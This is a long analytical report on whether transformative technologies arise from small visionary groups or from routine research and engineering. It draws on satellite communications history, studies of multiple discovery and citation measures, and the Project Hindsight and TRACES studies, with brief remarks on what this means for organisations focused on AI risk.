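# Who creates transformative technologies: dedicated visionary groups or routine research and engineering?

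## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

A transformative technology changes how a whole society lives and works, as the steam engine and the computer did. Scholars disagree about where such technologies come from. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2002) described two theories in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*. The first is that progress comes in small steps from the ordinary working of free markets and political systems. The second is that a revolutionary change sometimes needs a social movement, whose members have motives that ordinary institutions do not supply.

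Bainbridge words the second theory with "sometimes", so a single sound case in which a movement was indispensable would establish it, whereas a defender of the first theory has to explain every case. Disagreement remains about how often such movements make a difference, and at what point in a technology's life. Bainbridge had a stake in this debate, because he had argued in 1976 that a movement of enthusiasts did much to start space technology, and his later essay ends with a call for a new movement. Historians who stress the role of armies and states have since disputed his 1976 claim.

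A visionary group is a small set of people committed to a distant technological goal before there is a market, an established field or official support for it. Routine research and engineering is work that people do within established fields, firms and agencies for the usual reasons, such as publication, profit, defence or curiosity. Much of it is incremental improvement, in which small changes to an existing technology add up. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, give examples such as using a harder metal in a machine part, or reordering the operations in a steel plant so that the metal doesn't have to be reheated. Non-specialists don't notice such changes, and even specialists sometimes miss them.

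Funding distinguishes visionary groups from routine research and engineering more clearly than boldness does. The historian Patrick McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, uses the word "visioneer" for someone who does technical design work for a radical future technology and also promotes it to the public. Visioneers worked largely outside the system that funds most American scientists, and relied on money they could raise from entrepreneurs, private foundations and curious citizens. McCray observes that they asked "is it possible?" and rarely asked whether anyone needed the technology or would pay for it, but he says the same of the mainstream scientists who promoted supersonic airliners and missile defence.

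One person can do routine engineering and also belong to a visionary group. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, later famous for his science fiction, was an electronics officer in the Royal Air Force and a member of the British Interplanetary Society, a club of rocket enthusiasts that he had joined at nineteen. That autumn he published an article in the magazine *Wireless World* about satellites that would circle the Earth once every 24 hours, and so stay above the same region and relay television to it. His military service had given him experience of radar and communications, but his motive came from the society. *The prophet business* (Skogerboe and Baneke, 2025) quotes a 1980 speech in which Clarke recalled that he and his fellow "space cadets" wanted people to pay for the exploration of the Moon and planets, and were looking for something in space that would make money.

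### Four contributions

Asking who created satellite communications conflates at least four pieces of work: stating the goal, showing that it is feasible, building a first working version, and making it cheap and reliable enough for ordinary use. Different people did each of these.

Clarke stated the goal. His version carried a crew, whose main job would have been to change burnt-out vacuum tubes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spin Doctors*.

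Nearly a decade later, John R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, part of the telephone company AT&T, examined feasibility. David Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, thinks Pierce was perhaps the first to carefully evaluate both the technical options and the financial prospects. Pierce compared a passive mirror in space with satellites that amplify the signal, in medium and 24-hour orbits, and estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once. The first transatlantic telephone cable could carry 36 and cost $30 million to $50 million. Matching the satellite would have taken about 28 such cables, costing $0.8 billion to $1.4 billion, which would explain why Pierce asked whether a satellite would be worth a billion dollars. Feasibility is therefore economic as well as physical. Kline and Rosenberg's cautionary example is Concorde, which was brilliantly engineered but failed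 commercially.

Syncom 2, the first working satellite in a 24-hour orbit, came out of a cancelled radar project. In 1958 the Soviet Union was shifting from bombers to missiles, which made the radar that engineers at Hughes Aircraft, an American defence contractor, were working on obsolete. A department head told one of them, Harold Rosen, to find something else to do. Rosen and two colleagues had a design by the end of 1959, a prototype in 1960 and Syncom 2 in orbit in 1963. Smithsonian magazine reports that Rosen knew nothing of Clarke's proposal when he began, though a colleague soon showed him a paper by Pierce and another Bell engineer. Rosen was looking back over half a century, but his account suggests that Clarke probably didn't influence him directly. Clarke's idea may still have reached him through others, without Clarke's name attached.

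Satellite communication took decades to become cheap. By Whalen's figures, the cost of a satellite circuit to telephone companies fell from almost $100,000 to a few thousand dollars, and $30,000 dishes replaced ground antennas that had cost as much as $10 million. Such improvements often matter more than the original invention. Kline and Rosenberg cite John Enos's study of four new oil-refining processes, in which introducing a process cut costs by an average of 1.5 per cent a year and later improvements cut them by considerably more. Power stations needed 7 pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, yet most people would struggle to name any of the inventions responsible.

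The four contributions also don't have to come in order. Inventors built and refined the bicycle for a century without an acceptable analysis of why it stays upright with a rider on it, and at Hughes the engineers were available before they had a goal. A historian who credits visionaries and one who credits engineers may be looking at different stages of the same technology.

### Three counterfactual questions

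We can know who did each piece of work without knowing how much it mattered that they did it. The counterfactual impact of a person or group is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. To assess it, we need to ask whether the technology would have come anyway, when, and in what form or under whose control.

In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, a draft on counterfactuals in the history of technology, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2001) uses the European discovery of America to separate whether something happens from when it happens. Given fifteenth-century ships and navigation, and European greed and curiosity, he thinks it reasonable to call the discovery inevitable, though not its date. If Columbus had stayed at home, someone else would have sailed sooner or later. If the advances in seafaring had also been missing, the discovery would have been less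 likely.

The answer, then, depends on how much one removes from history. Mokyr mainly considers large removals. He argues that if the West had never existed, humanity would probably never have had digital computers. To test the importance of visionary groups, one removes far less, perhaps a few dozen people, and leaves the surrounding knowledge, firms and governments in place. The usual reason for thinking that such a small removal seldom decides whether a technology arrives is simultaneous invention. For example, within about a year of Clarke's proposal, Louis Ridenour, a professor contributing to a study for the US Army Air Forces, proposed a similar plan, according to the magazine Invention & Technology.

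An invention can arrive long after it becomes physically possible. Mokyr lists devices that earlier societies could have made but nobody thought of, including the wheelbarrow, spectacles and barbed wire. Chemists had largely finished the basic research on synthetic rubber before the First World War, according to Kline and Rosenberg, but natural rubber was so cheap that the synthetic product had poor prospects until the Second World War cut off supplies. A visionary group might have brought the wheelbarrow forward by centuries just by thinking of it, but it could have done little for synthetic rubber unless it found a patron willing to pay for a product that made no commercial sense.

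A technology's form and who will control it can remain undecided even after its arrival is practically certain. By the middle of 1961, American organisations were developing four communications satellites: AT&T's Telstar and RCA's Relay for medium orbits, and Hughes's Syncom and the Defense Department's Advent for the 24-hour orbit. With four projects under way, somebody was going to send telephone calls through space in the 1960s. AT&T hoped to have an operating system quickly, but in 1962 Congress passed a law that led to a new company, Comsat. Comsat turned down a joint AT&T and RCA design and bought from Hughes. The Defense Department had meanwhile cancelled Advent, and Whalen writes that people took this as a sign that 24-hour satellites in general were finished.

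If Rosen's team had never formed, satellite telephony would very probably have come anyway, perhaps just as soon, but using dozens of satellites in lower orbits, at least for some years. The team had little effect on whether the technology arrived but a large effect on the form it took. Fist, Burga and Hwang apply similar reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI) in *Preparing for Launch*. They argue that where and in what order new capabilities appear may matter as much as which ones appear, and they want the United States to speed up the beneficial and defensive ones.

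### Survivorship and hindsight

Survivorship bias is the error of judging only from successes when the failures are no longer visible. McCray writes that unrealised visions of the future "litter the past". One of them belonged to Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who in the 1970s drew up detailed designs for human settlements in open space and estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion. *The New York Times* reported a meeting on the idea on its front page, and Congress invited O'Neill to testify. By 1980 dozens of pro-space groups claimed some 40,000 members between them. Nobody has built a space settlement. O'Neill had technical skill and a following. A historian who studied only visionaries whose technologies arrived could find both traits in all of them and still not learn whether either trait helps.

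A fair test would need to count the technologies that arrived with a visionary group behind them, the technologies that arrived without one, the groups that pushed for something that never arrived, and the possible technologies that had no champion and never appeared. No one can count the last of these, and popular histories deal mostly with the first.

The same distortion also favors routine work. Kline and Rosenberg report a tabulation of more than a thousand innovations, almost three-quarters of which began with a perceived market need and only a quarter with a perceived technical opportunity. Because the tabulation includes only successes, it cannot show how often engineers who start from a market need fail, and so it supports the routine view less strongly than it seems to. Kline and Rosenberg also say that the overwhelming majority of inventions on record at the US Patent Office never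 went on sale.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as inevitable. It usually favours the routine view, because nobody's commitment matters if the outcome was coming anyway. Mokyr complained in 2001 that people dismissed the electric car as something that "never could have been"; manufacturers now sell electric cars by the million. The cancelled Advent satellite is a smaller example. Its design used three-axis control to keep it steady, while Hughes kept its own satellites steady by spinning them. Advent's failure seemed to discredit three-axis control, but Hughes had adopted it by the early 1990s.

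Hindsight can also exaggerate a visionary's importance. Clarke's article drew little attention in 1945. It became prominent evidence that he was a prophet only in the years after 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Clarke encouraged this reputation, and politicians, companies and space agencies used it for their own ends. *Wireless World* reprinted the article in 1991 and said that it had "created a sensation" on its first appearance. In a letter that Skogerboe and Baneke cite from his papers, Clarke told the editors that he could not recall any reaction at all.

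Better evidence comes from documents written before the outcome was known, such as budgets, letters and dated predictions, and from samples chosen without regard to success. The visionary theory gains support when the knowledge and demand for a technology both existed, but it advanced only where a committed group pushed it. The theory loses support when several unconnected teams reached the same result within a few years.

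### Why risk-focused organisations need an answer

A risk-focused organisation, one whose main purpose is to reduce the dangers of a technology, has to decide whom to watch and whom to persuade. If small committed groups start dangerous technologies, its staff should read enthusiasts' newsletters and go to their meetings long before a market exists, and changing a few minds could change the outcome. If routine research would produce the same technology anyway, talking one group out of its project gains little, and the staff should focus on the agencies, firms and legislatures that set the terms for everyone. A wrong guess can do harm as well as waste money, because warning people about a powerful technology also draws attention to its power. Ben Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the people who most feared AI have so far only accelerated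 it. This is true only if AI companies would have started later or grown more slowly without the attention and money that worried people brought them.

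## Would someone else have made the same invention?

A multiple is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently at about the same time, and a singleton is one that only one person or team makes. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and for Elisha Gray filed rival telephone designs at the US Patent Office on the same day. Scholars who think an invention will appear at about the same time no matter who works on it have collected such cases for about two centuries. They reason that if Bell had never been born, Gray would have supplied the telephone, so Bell's counterfactual impact was small.

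### The argument from multiples

In 1922, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 cases of people independently making the same discovery or invention. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 264, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later found 1,434. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that Simonton's list took a decade of searching by hand. The best-known examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In some cases, it is very unlikely that one person borrowed from the other. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that matters in number theory, appeared in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) cites research that found no sign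 of contact between the two men.

There are ordinary reasons to expect several people to make the same invention independently at about the same time. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) points out that many inventors respond to the same consumer demand, and that a sudden change in supply, such as a much cheaper battery, makes many devices feasible at once. Inventors also build on each other's work. A flash of genius could come at any time, but the next step in a long process will probably come soon after the previous one, and several people may be in a position to take it.

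In 1961 Merton went further, arguing that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation and that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). A discovery can look like a singleton because, once somebody publishes it, everyone else who might have made it reads about it and turns to another problem. This is plausible, but it makes Merton's claim very hard to refute, since multiples support it and singletons don't count against it. Merton seems to have known this, as he called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible" (quoted by Whitty).

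Merton still thought individual genius mattered. His *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) describes a great scientist as the equivalent of a considerable number of lesser ones. Others would eventually have made all of that scientist's discoveries, but it would have taken many people. On this view, the main effect of losing a genius would be to delay discoveries.

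Simonton compiled a much longer list of multiples than Merton and drew a different conclusion from it. When he was a graduate student at Harvard, a sociology professor told him that multiples proved genius was not a legitimate subject for psychologists. In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* (2018), Simonton accepts that multiples are common but denies that they are evidence that society determines what people discover.

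### How common are multiples?

A list of multiples doesn't show what share of all inventions were multiples. Ogburn and Thomas found 148 by searching for them rather than by sampling inventions, and 148 would be most of 200 inventions but a negligible share of two million.

Some later researchers did start from a whole population of ideas. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, summarizes their results. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics. 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said that it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, normally deposit their models in a shared database before they publish, so Ryan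 Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when two teams were working on closely related proteins. They found this for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

The figure for patents is far lower. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. The Patent Office settled rival claims in proceedings called interferences, and decided 1,329 of them between 1998 and 2014. Clancy divides that number by about 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02 per cent.

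These low rates do not show that most inventions depend on one person. They count only races so close that neither team had yet heard of the other's result, and leave out anyone who would have got there five years later. They also weight trivial and important ideas equally. Clancy himself concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Patent lawsuits provide similar evidence. Lemley cites his own study with Christopher Cotropia, which suggests that 90 to 98 per cent of modern cases are against independent inventors rather than copiers. Owners seldom sue over worthless patents, so these cases tend to involve inventions that many people wanted to make.

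### What chance alone would produce

Suppose that researchers work independently and that every possible discovery is equally likely to be made. The number of people who make each discovery then follows the Poisson distribution. If the average number is m, the probability that exactly k people make a given discovery is mᵏe⁻ᵐ/k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

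If each possible discovery has one discoverer on average, the probability is 0.37 that nobody makes it, 0.37 that one person does and 0.26 that two or more do. Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, about 370 would go unmade. A historian would see only the other 630, of which 42 per cent would be multiples. Those multiples would make a long list, and the historian might well conclude from it that discoveries are inevitable, even though more than a third were never made.

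| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | One | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries that somebody makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 84% |

The protein figure of 2.9 per cent fits an average of about 0.06, which would mean that 94 per cent of the possible discoveries went unmade. This applies only to the length of one race, perhaps a year or two, and a team may take up a neglected protein the next year. But it shows that we can learn little from the existence of multiples alone, because they occur whether researchers find nearly everything or hardly anything.

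Merton made a similar point in 1963 without the formula. He wrote that historians know which scientists made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. He was arguing with officials who wanted to save money by ending "wasteful duplication". If they gave only one grant for each problem, he warned, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

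### Two studies of citations

Li and colleagues tried to test Merton's claim on millions of papers. They used the disruption index, which other researchers had devised to distinguish work that replaces its predecessors from work that adds to them. The index takes the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, subtracts the number that cite both the paper and its references, and divides the result by the number that cite the paper, its references or both. The score runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4.

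Li and colleagues argue that a high score means a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, much as light bulbs replaced candles. They took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and counted those that shared a most-cited reference as multiples. Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper count as multiples because both took up Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on the limits of mathematical proof.

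Most of these groups are small, but a few are far larger than the Poisson model would produce. This pattern appears in Merton's list, Simonton's list and 880 cases from the protein database. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton had the wrong mathematical model but was right that discoveries are inevitable.

The long tail doesn't support that conclusion. A long tail can arise because some problems attract many more researchers than others. Suppose that a tenth of possible discoveries have 5.5 discoverers on average and the rest have half a discoverer. The overall average is still one, but 55 per cent of the discoveries go unmade, compared with 37 per cent when all are equally attractive. When researchers crowd around the same few questions, they leave more gaps elsewhere. A long tail could also arise because researchers follow one another's lead, but then the papers in a group are not independent,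 and the argument from multiples requires independence.

Also, two papers that displace the same older paper may not report the same discovery. Church and Turing did make the same discovery. Each independently showed that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in formal logic, and Turing proved that his definition of computation was equivalent to Church's. Li and colleagues also pair James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, because both replaced an incorrect three-stranded model. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, so we can't tell from this pair what either team would have done without the other.

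Li and colleagues' statistical check is too coarse to settle the question. Among the highest-scoring papers, 62 per cent share a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5 per cent expected by chance. But their scheme has only 292 fields, and one of them, molecular biology, contains thousands of separate problems. The comparison with candles has the same weakness, since gas lamps also replaced candles but are a different invention from light bulbs. Even the classic lists have this problem. They credit several people with discovering the conservation of energy, but the historian Thomas Kuhn, whom Whitty quotes, thought these people had produced different pieces of a theory that others soon put together.

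Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that the index also misses real multiples. When two teams publish the same discovery and cite each other, later authors tend to cite both, and the index then treats each paper as an addition to older work. In November 1974, teams under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle in papers published in the same journal issue. Because the papers cited each other, one scored −0.64 when it would otherwise have scored 0.80. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on why particles have mass scored −0.27 instead of 0.28 because he cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the same idea. A cut-off of 0.2, like the one Li and colleagues used, would discard both Higgs's paper and the low-scoring 1974 paper.

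Kim and colleagues built a different measure, which represents each paper by the kind of later work that draws on it. In a collection of some 330,000 physics papers, they found 18,417 pairs from the same year that later physicists had used in nearly the same way. They checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and judged that 64 were simultaneous discoveries.

That is 80 per cent, but in 30 of the 64 cases the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, which is no evidence of whether anyone else would have made it. The other 34, or 43 per cent of the papers checked, mention an independent counterpart, in one case with the words "Recently, we became aware of similar work". These are good evidence, because the authors had good reason to keep quiet about a rival. But they can't be used to estimate the share of all discoveries that are multiples, since Kim and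 colleagues chose the 80 papers for being famous and for having a near twin.

### Watt and the Wright brothers

Citation studies cover science, but most of the technologies relevant to this report are machines. Lemley claims that almost all significant new technologies are invented simultaneously or nearly simultaneously, including pioneering ones that seem in hindsight to break with everything before them. John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied on the patent-law site IPWatchdog that none of the examples they had examined was a simultaneous or nearly simultaneous invention. Their dispute is about patents, which are harder to justify if someone else would have made the invention anyway.

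James Watt improved the steam engine rather than inventing it. Thomas Newcomen's engines had been pumping water out of mines since 1712, and Watt's main contribution, in the 1760s, was a separate condenser that saved a great deal of fuel. Lemley cites the historian David Miller, who describes widespread interest in steam engines at the time and thinks others were experimenting independently along similar lines. However, this doesn't show that anyone else was about to build a separate condenser.

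In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley writes that his critics faulted him for neglecting the claims in Watt's patent, the clauses that define what an inventor owns, although eighteenth-century patents had no claims. He adds that they seem to agree with him that the steam engine developed through successive improvements. Such improvements show that no one person invented the whole engine, and perhaps that each step was small enough for other people to manage. But only simultaneous invention, in which a second inventor takes the same step at about the same time, shows that the first inventor wasn't needed. Lemley's article often fails to distinguish successive improvement from simultaneous invention.

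The aeroplane is a harder case for him. By 1899, he writes, aviation enthusiasts took for granted the fixed wing, fuselage and tail that George Cayley had described decades earlier, and Horatio Phillips's curved wing sections. Otto Lilienthal had flown gliders. Orville and Wilbur Wright asked the Smithsonian Institution for everything it had on flight, and took advice from an experienced engineer, Octave Chanute. They added control, using a single cable that twisted the wings to steer the machine and turned the rudder at the same time to keep it stable.

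Howells and Katznelson answer that the Wrights added the ability to fly. Nobody had made a controlled powered flight before the Wrights, and Howells and Katznelson say that nobody did afterwards without infringing the Wrights' patent or crashing. The dates contradict Lemley's description of the brothers and Glenn Curtiss as rivals in a race to be first. The Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903 and flew that December, whereas Curtiss was an engine maker who first approached the field in May 1906, when he tried to sell the Wrights his motors.

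In his reply, Lemley says he discussed 33 inventions and his critics addressed four, two of which they did not really dispute. He says they ignored Joseph Swan, who patented a light bulb in Britain in 1879, the same year Thomas Edison patented his in America. He names no such rival to the Wrights. The nearest candidate is probably Alberto Santos-Dumont, who flew a powered aeroplane in Paris in the autumn of 1906, although French experimenters had by then heard about the Wrights' gliders from Chanute. So many people were building gliders and light engines that somebody else would very likely have flown within a decade, though not at about the same time as the Wrights.

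Lemley has a stronger case with the telegraph, which Howells and Katznelson did not challenge. The US Supreme Court found in the 1850s that Samuel Morse and three European inventors had worked so close together in time that none could have borrowed from another. Howells and Katznelson cite the rarity of patent interferences as proof that simultaneous invention hardly ever happens. This is weak evidence about pioneering inventions, because nearly all of the millions of patents counted are for minor ones.

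### Whether, when and in what form

Cases in which people independently made the same discovery are most useful for judging whether it would have been made at all. Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist, left many of his discoveries unpublished, and later scientists made them again without knowing of his work. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem in algebra, and another mathematician later noticed that most of it was already in Camille Jordan's 1870 book. Both cases are close to the ideal experiment of removing a discovery from history and seeing whether someone makes it again.

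It doesn't always seem likely that someone else would have made the same invention. Whitty describes a 1977 conjecture about colouring networks that a doctoral student, Tom Fowler, proved in 1998. The proof needed difficult methods that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered, and Whitty thinks it was very unlikely that anyone else would have proved it at the same time. An invention that needs rare skills, or that few people want, may have no second inventor. Lists of inventions made independently by more than one person also can't include devices that nobody thought of, such as Mokyr's example of the wheelbarrow in the centuries before it existed.

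Multiples tell us less about when someone else would have made the invention. Two telephone designs reached the Patent Office on the same day, but the gap for Jordan's theorem was 109 years. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is a constant 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. For an idea that many people are pursuing, the annual chance might be 30 per cent, which would leave only a 17 per cent chance that it remained unpublished after five years. The delay from losing one team therefore depends mainly on how many others are trying, and anyone who hopes to slow a technology by stopping one developer would need to know that number.

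Wars provide a rough test because they cut scientists off from one another. Clancy reports that after 1914 the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from the other side of the war fell by 85 per cent. The topics of the two sides' papers also drifted further apart each year until the war ended, whereas they should have stayed much the same if discoveries had been due at particular dates. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans neglected. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, before he found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Clancy cautions that it is far from clear how much the quality of American mathematics improved when the isolation ended, so the work Americans had missed may have been useful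 but not fundamental.

Multiples are very weak evidence about what form an invention would otherwise have taken or who would have controlled it. Counting two inventions as the same means ignoring their differences, which can matter a great deal later. Church's and Turing's definitions of computation are equivalent, but Church's is a notation for functions and Turing's is an imaginary machine. Watt's patent may have changed the steam engine more than his absence would have delayed it. George Selgin and John Turner, whom Lemley cites, argue that the patent drove rivals to high-pressure engines, which they might otherwise have left alone. Lemley credits those engines with making steam power practical. In aviation, without the Wrights, another inventor might have flown a few years later and not sued anyone. The Wrights used their patent against Curtiss and other builders until the First World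 War, when the US government made the companies license their patents to one another.

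## Where do inventions come from when they are traced back?

Lists of simultaneous inventions help us judge whether someone else would have made an invention. To learn why its inventors were working on it, several groups of researchers have traced finished technologies back to their origins. They list the discoveries and inventions that made each technology possible, find out who made them and who paid, and classify each one, for example as science or engineering. The results support the routine view if most of these advances came from ordinary assignments in firms and government laboratories, and the visionary view if they repeatedly came from people with a distant goal of their own.

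### Tracing weapons

In the mid-1960s the US Defense Department was spending more than a billion dollars a year on research, and its officials wanted to know what they were getting for the money. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) gives their answer, based on a study of 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. Where possible, teams of scientists and engineers compared each one with the equipment it had replaced and looked for anything new in the design. They asked the designers where each new idea had come from, then asked the people the designers named, and so on until they reached whoever had thought of it. They called each step an event, meaning a new idea together with the work that first showed it was feasible.

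The teams documented 710 events and classed 91 per cent of them as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all of the science was work on an assigned problem. Science done for knowledge alone made up about 0.2 per cent of all events, or one or two events. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technology events drew on any science from after 1935. The others relied on nineteenth-century theory or on trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation.

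Most of the work was done to meet a military need. In 61 per cent of events, people were working towards a particular weapon system, and in another 27 per cent, towards something a whole class of weapons needed.

No single event explained much of the improvement. Five to seven events made the howitzer light enough for a helicopter to carry and extended its range by about 40 per cent, but getting from the first Minuteman missile to the second took about 50. *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, reported that only 10 per cent of the innovations in the newer weapons had existed when engineers designed the older ones. The earlier designers had therefore overlooked little, because other people had yet to do most of the work.

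*Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick et al., 1965), a pilot study by the consultants Arthur D. Little, came to a similar conclusion. It examined several hundred ideas behind six weapons and found only two major breakthroughs, the transistor and a high-temperature shock tube that advanced the study of gases. The rest were modest innovations that depended on one another. For example, a faster search rate in a torpedo's guidance system was useful only because other engineers had improved its fuel and motor.

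Different people seem to get fairly similar results with this method. Two teams studied the same torpedo separately, and although one found almost 40 per cent more events, its list included about 90 per cent of the other's. Both teams found essentially the same proportions of events by funder and type of laboratory. But the teams had only about three months for each weapon, and Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, estimated that they had found between a third and a half of the events that a more thorough search would have found.

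### The National Science Foundation's reply

An early version of the results caused controversy in 1966 because it seemed to show that basic research was nearly useless to the armed forces. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), from the Illinois Institute of Technology.

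TRACES followed five civilian innovations back as far as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping reactive molecules) and magnetic ferrites, compounds used in early computer memories. It traced ferrites from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the early 1950s, when computer makers first used them commercially. The work in between, on telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, took place in company and public laboratories around the world, with gaps of many years.

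The researchers sorted the events into non-mission research, done for knowledge alone; mission-oriented research, funded to meet a stated practical need; and development. About 70 per cent of the events were non-mission research, and these were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation appeared.

The NSF and the Defense Department both had an interest in the answer. NSF staff worked closely with the TRACES researchers, and Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight. Most of the Hindsight investigators worked for the Defense Department, and one of their main findings was that the department had paid, directly or indirectly, for 94 per cent of the events. The method has remained popular with organisations that need to justify a budget. Ratches and Lyons modelled *Critical Technology Events (CTEs)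 that Support the Rationale for Army Laboratories* on Hindsight.

### Why the results differ

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies traced | 20 pieces of military equipment, mostly improved versions of older ones | 5 new civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | Mostly 1945, but 1935 for science | 1850s |
| Latest events | During engineering development of the weapon | First introduction of the innovation |
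| Share of events from research done for knowledge alone | About 0.2% | About 70% |

People usually attribute the disagreement to how far back researchers looked for events. Hindsight covered roughly 20 years. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, science done to solve an assigned problem typically reached a weapon design in nine years, while science done for knowledge alone could take 20 years or more. A study that covers a short period therefore excludes much of the science done for knowledge alone.

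We can estimate how much a 20-year window matters from the dates in TRACES. Twenty years before the innovations appeared, scientists had already completed 70 per cent of the non-mission events but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. If 70 out of 100 events were non-mission research, the window would remove 49 of those and leave 21. If the other 30 events all followed the dates for mission-oriented research, about 19 would remain. Non-mission research would then make up 21 of the 40 remaining events, or 53 per cent. That is well below 70 per cent but far above 0.2 per cent, so the window explains only part of the difference.

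The results also depend on which technologies are studied. Comparing a new missile with an old one leaves out the science that made missiles possible, because both depend on it. Isenson conceded that a study of the first atomic bomb would have looked very different, since a few events involving Albert Einstein, Enrico Fermi and some other physicists account for most of it. TRACES has the opposite bias, because it covered new technologies and stopped counting events when each was introduced, which left out the years of engineering that usually follow. In Hindsight, 60 per cent of the events behind the second Minuteman came after its development had begun.

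The transistor shows how much depends on classification. Hindsight identified eight events in its history, all at Bell Laboratories. The Hindsight staff classed them all as science directed at a practical problem, reasoning that Bell Laboratories was obviously interested in applications. The TRACES definition depended on whether the search for knowledge had motivated the work, so a physicist's study of crystals at the same laboratory could have counted as non-mission if curiosity had motivated it. A separate TRACES team also classified the events for each innovation.

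Science that engineers learned as students is especially hard to trace. Bastress and colleagues found that an innovator often did not know which basic knowledge he had used or who had discovered it, because it was already in textbooks. Isenson thought that undirected science benefited the Defense Department most by training scientists and engineers, which his count of events did not measure. He also wrote that such science had been of immense value over 50 years or more.

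The studies therefore conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Research done for knowledge alone often makes a new kind of technology possible decades before it appears, and engineers with practical assignments make most of the improvements to it. Neither result gives much support to the visionary theory. Curiosity and defence contracts are both ordinary reasons for doing research, so the Defense Department and the NSF were largely arguing about which kind of routine work deserved the credit.

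### Should every event count equally?

Hindsight gave every event the same weight. The transistor's eight events make up about 1 per cent of the total, and each counts as much as the event on welding aluminium for the howitzer. Critics call this the problem of equal priority. If a few events matter far more than the rest, science's share of the events may be very different from its share of the benefit.

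Isenson defended equal weights on the grounds that all the events behind one weapon had essentially equal value. He argued that even with the transistor, a missile's guidance computer would have been useless if it still had large, leaky capacitors, transformers with huge iron cores and lead storage batteries.

This shows that the missile needed every part, but not that every part was equally hard to replace. Once transistors had created a demand for smaller capacitors, many firms could probably have made one, but far fewer could have invented the transistor. Counterfactual impact depends on how soon someone else would have done the same work, which a count of events doesn't measure. Isenson himself said that equal weighting was valid only within a single weapon system, and the transistor went into a great many.

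Neither Hindsight nor TRACES included research that led nowhere, so both are open to survivorship bias. Isenson doubted that anyone could define a failure. The Navaho missile never entered service, but work on its guidance and engines was one of the richest sources of technology for the other weapons.

### Major inventions by individuals

Another approach is to study only important inventions, as John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman did in *The Sources of Invention* (1958). They collected 61, nearly all from the twentieth century, and judged that more than half were the work of individuals rather than company research laboratories. Their examples of individual work include the jet engine, xerography and the catalytic cracking of petroleum, which breaks heavy oil into petrol. Nylon and the transistor came from company laboratories.

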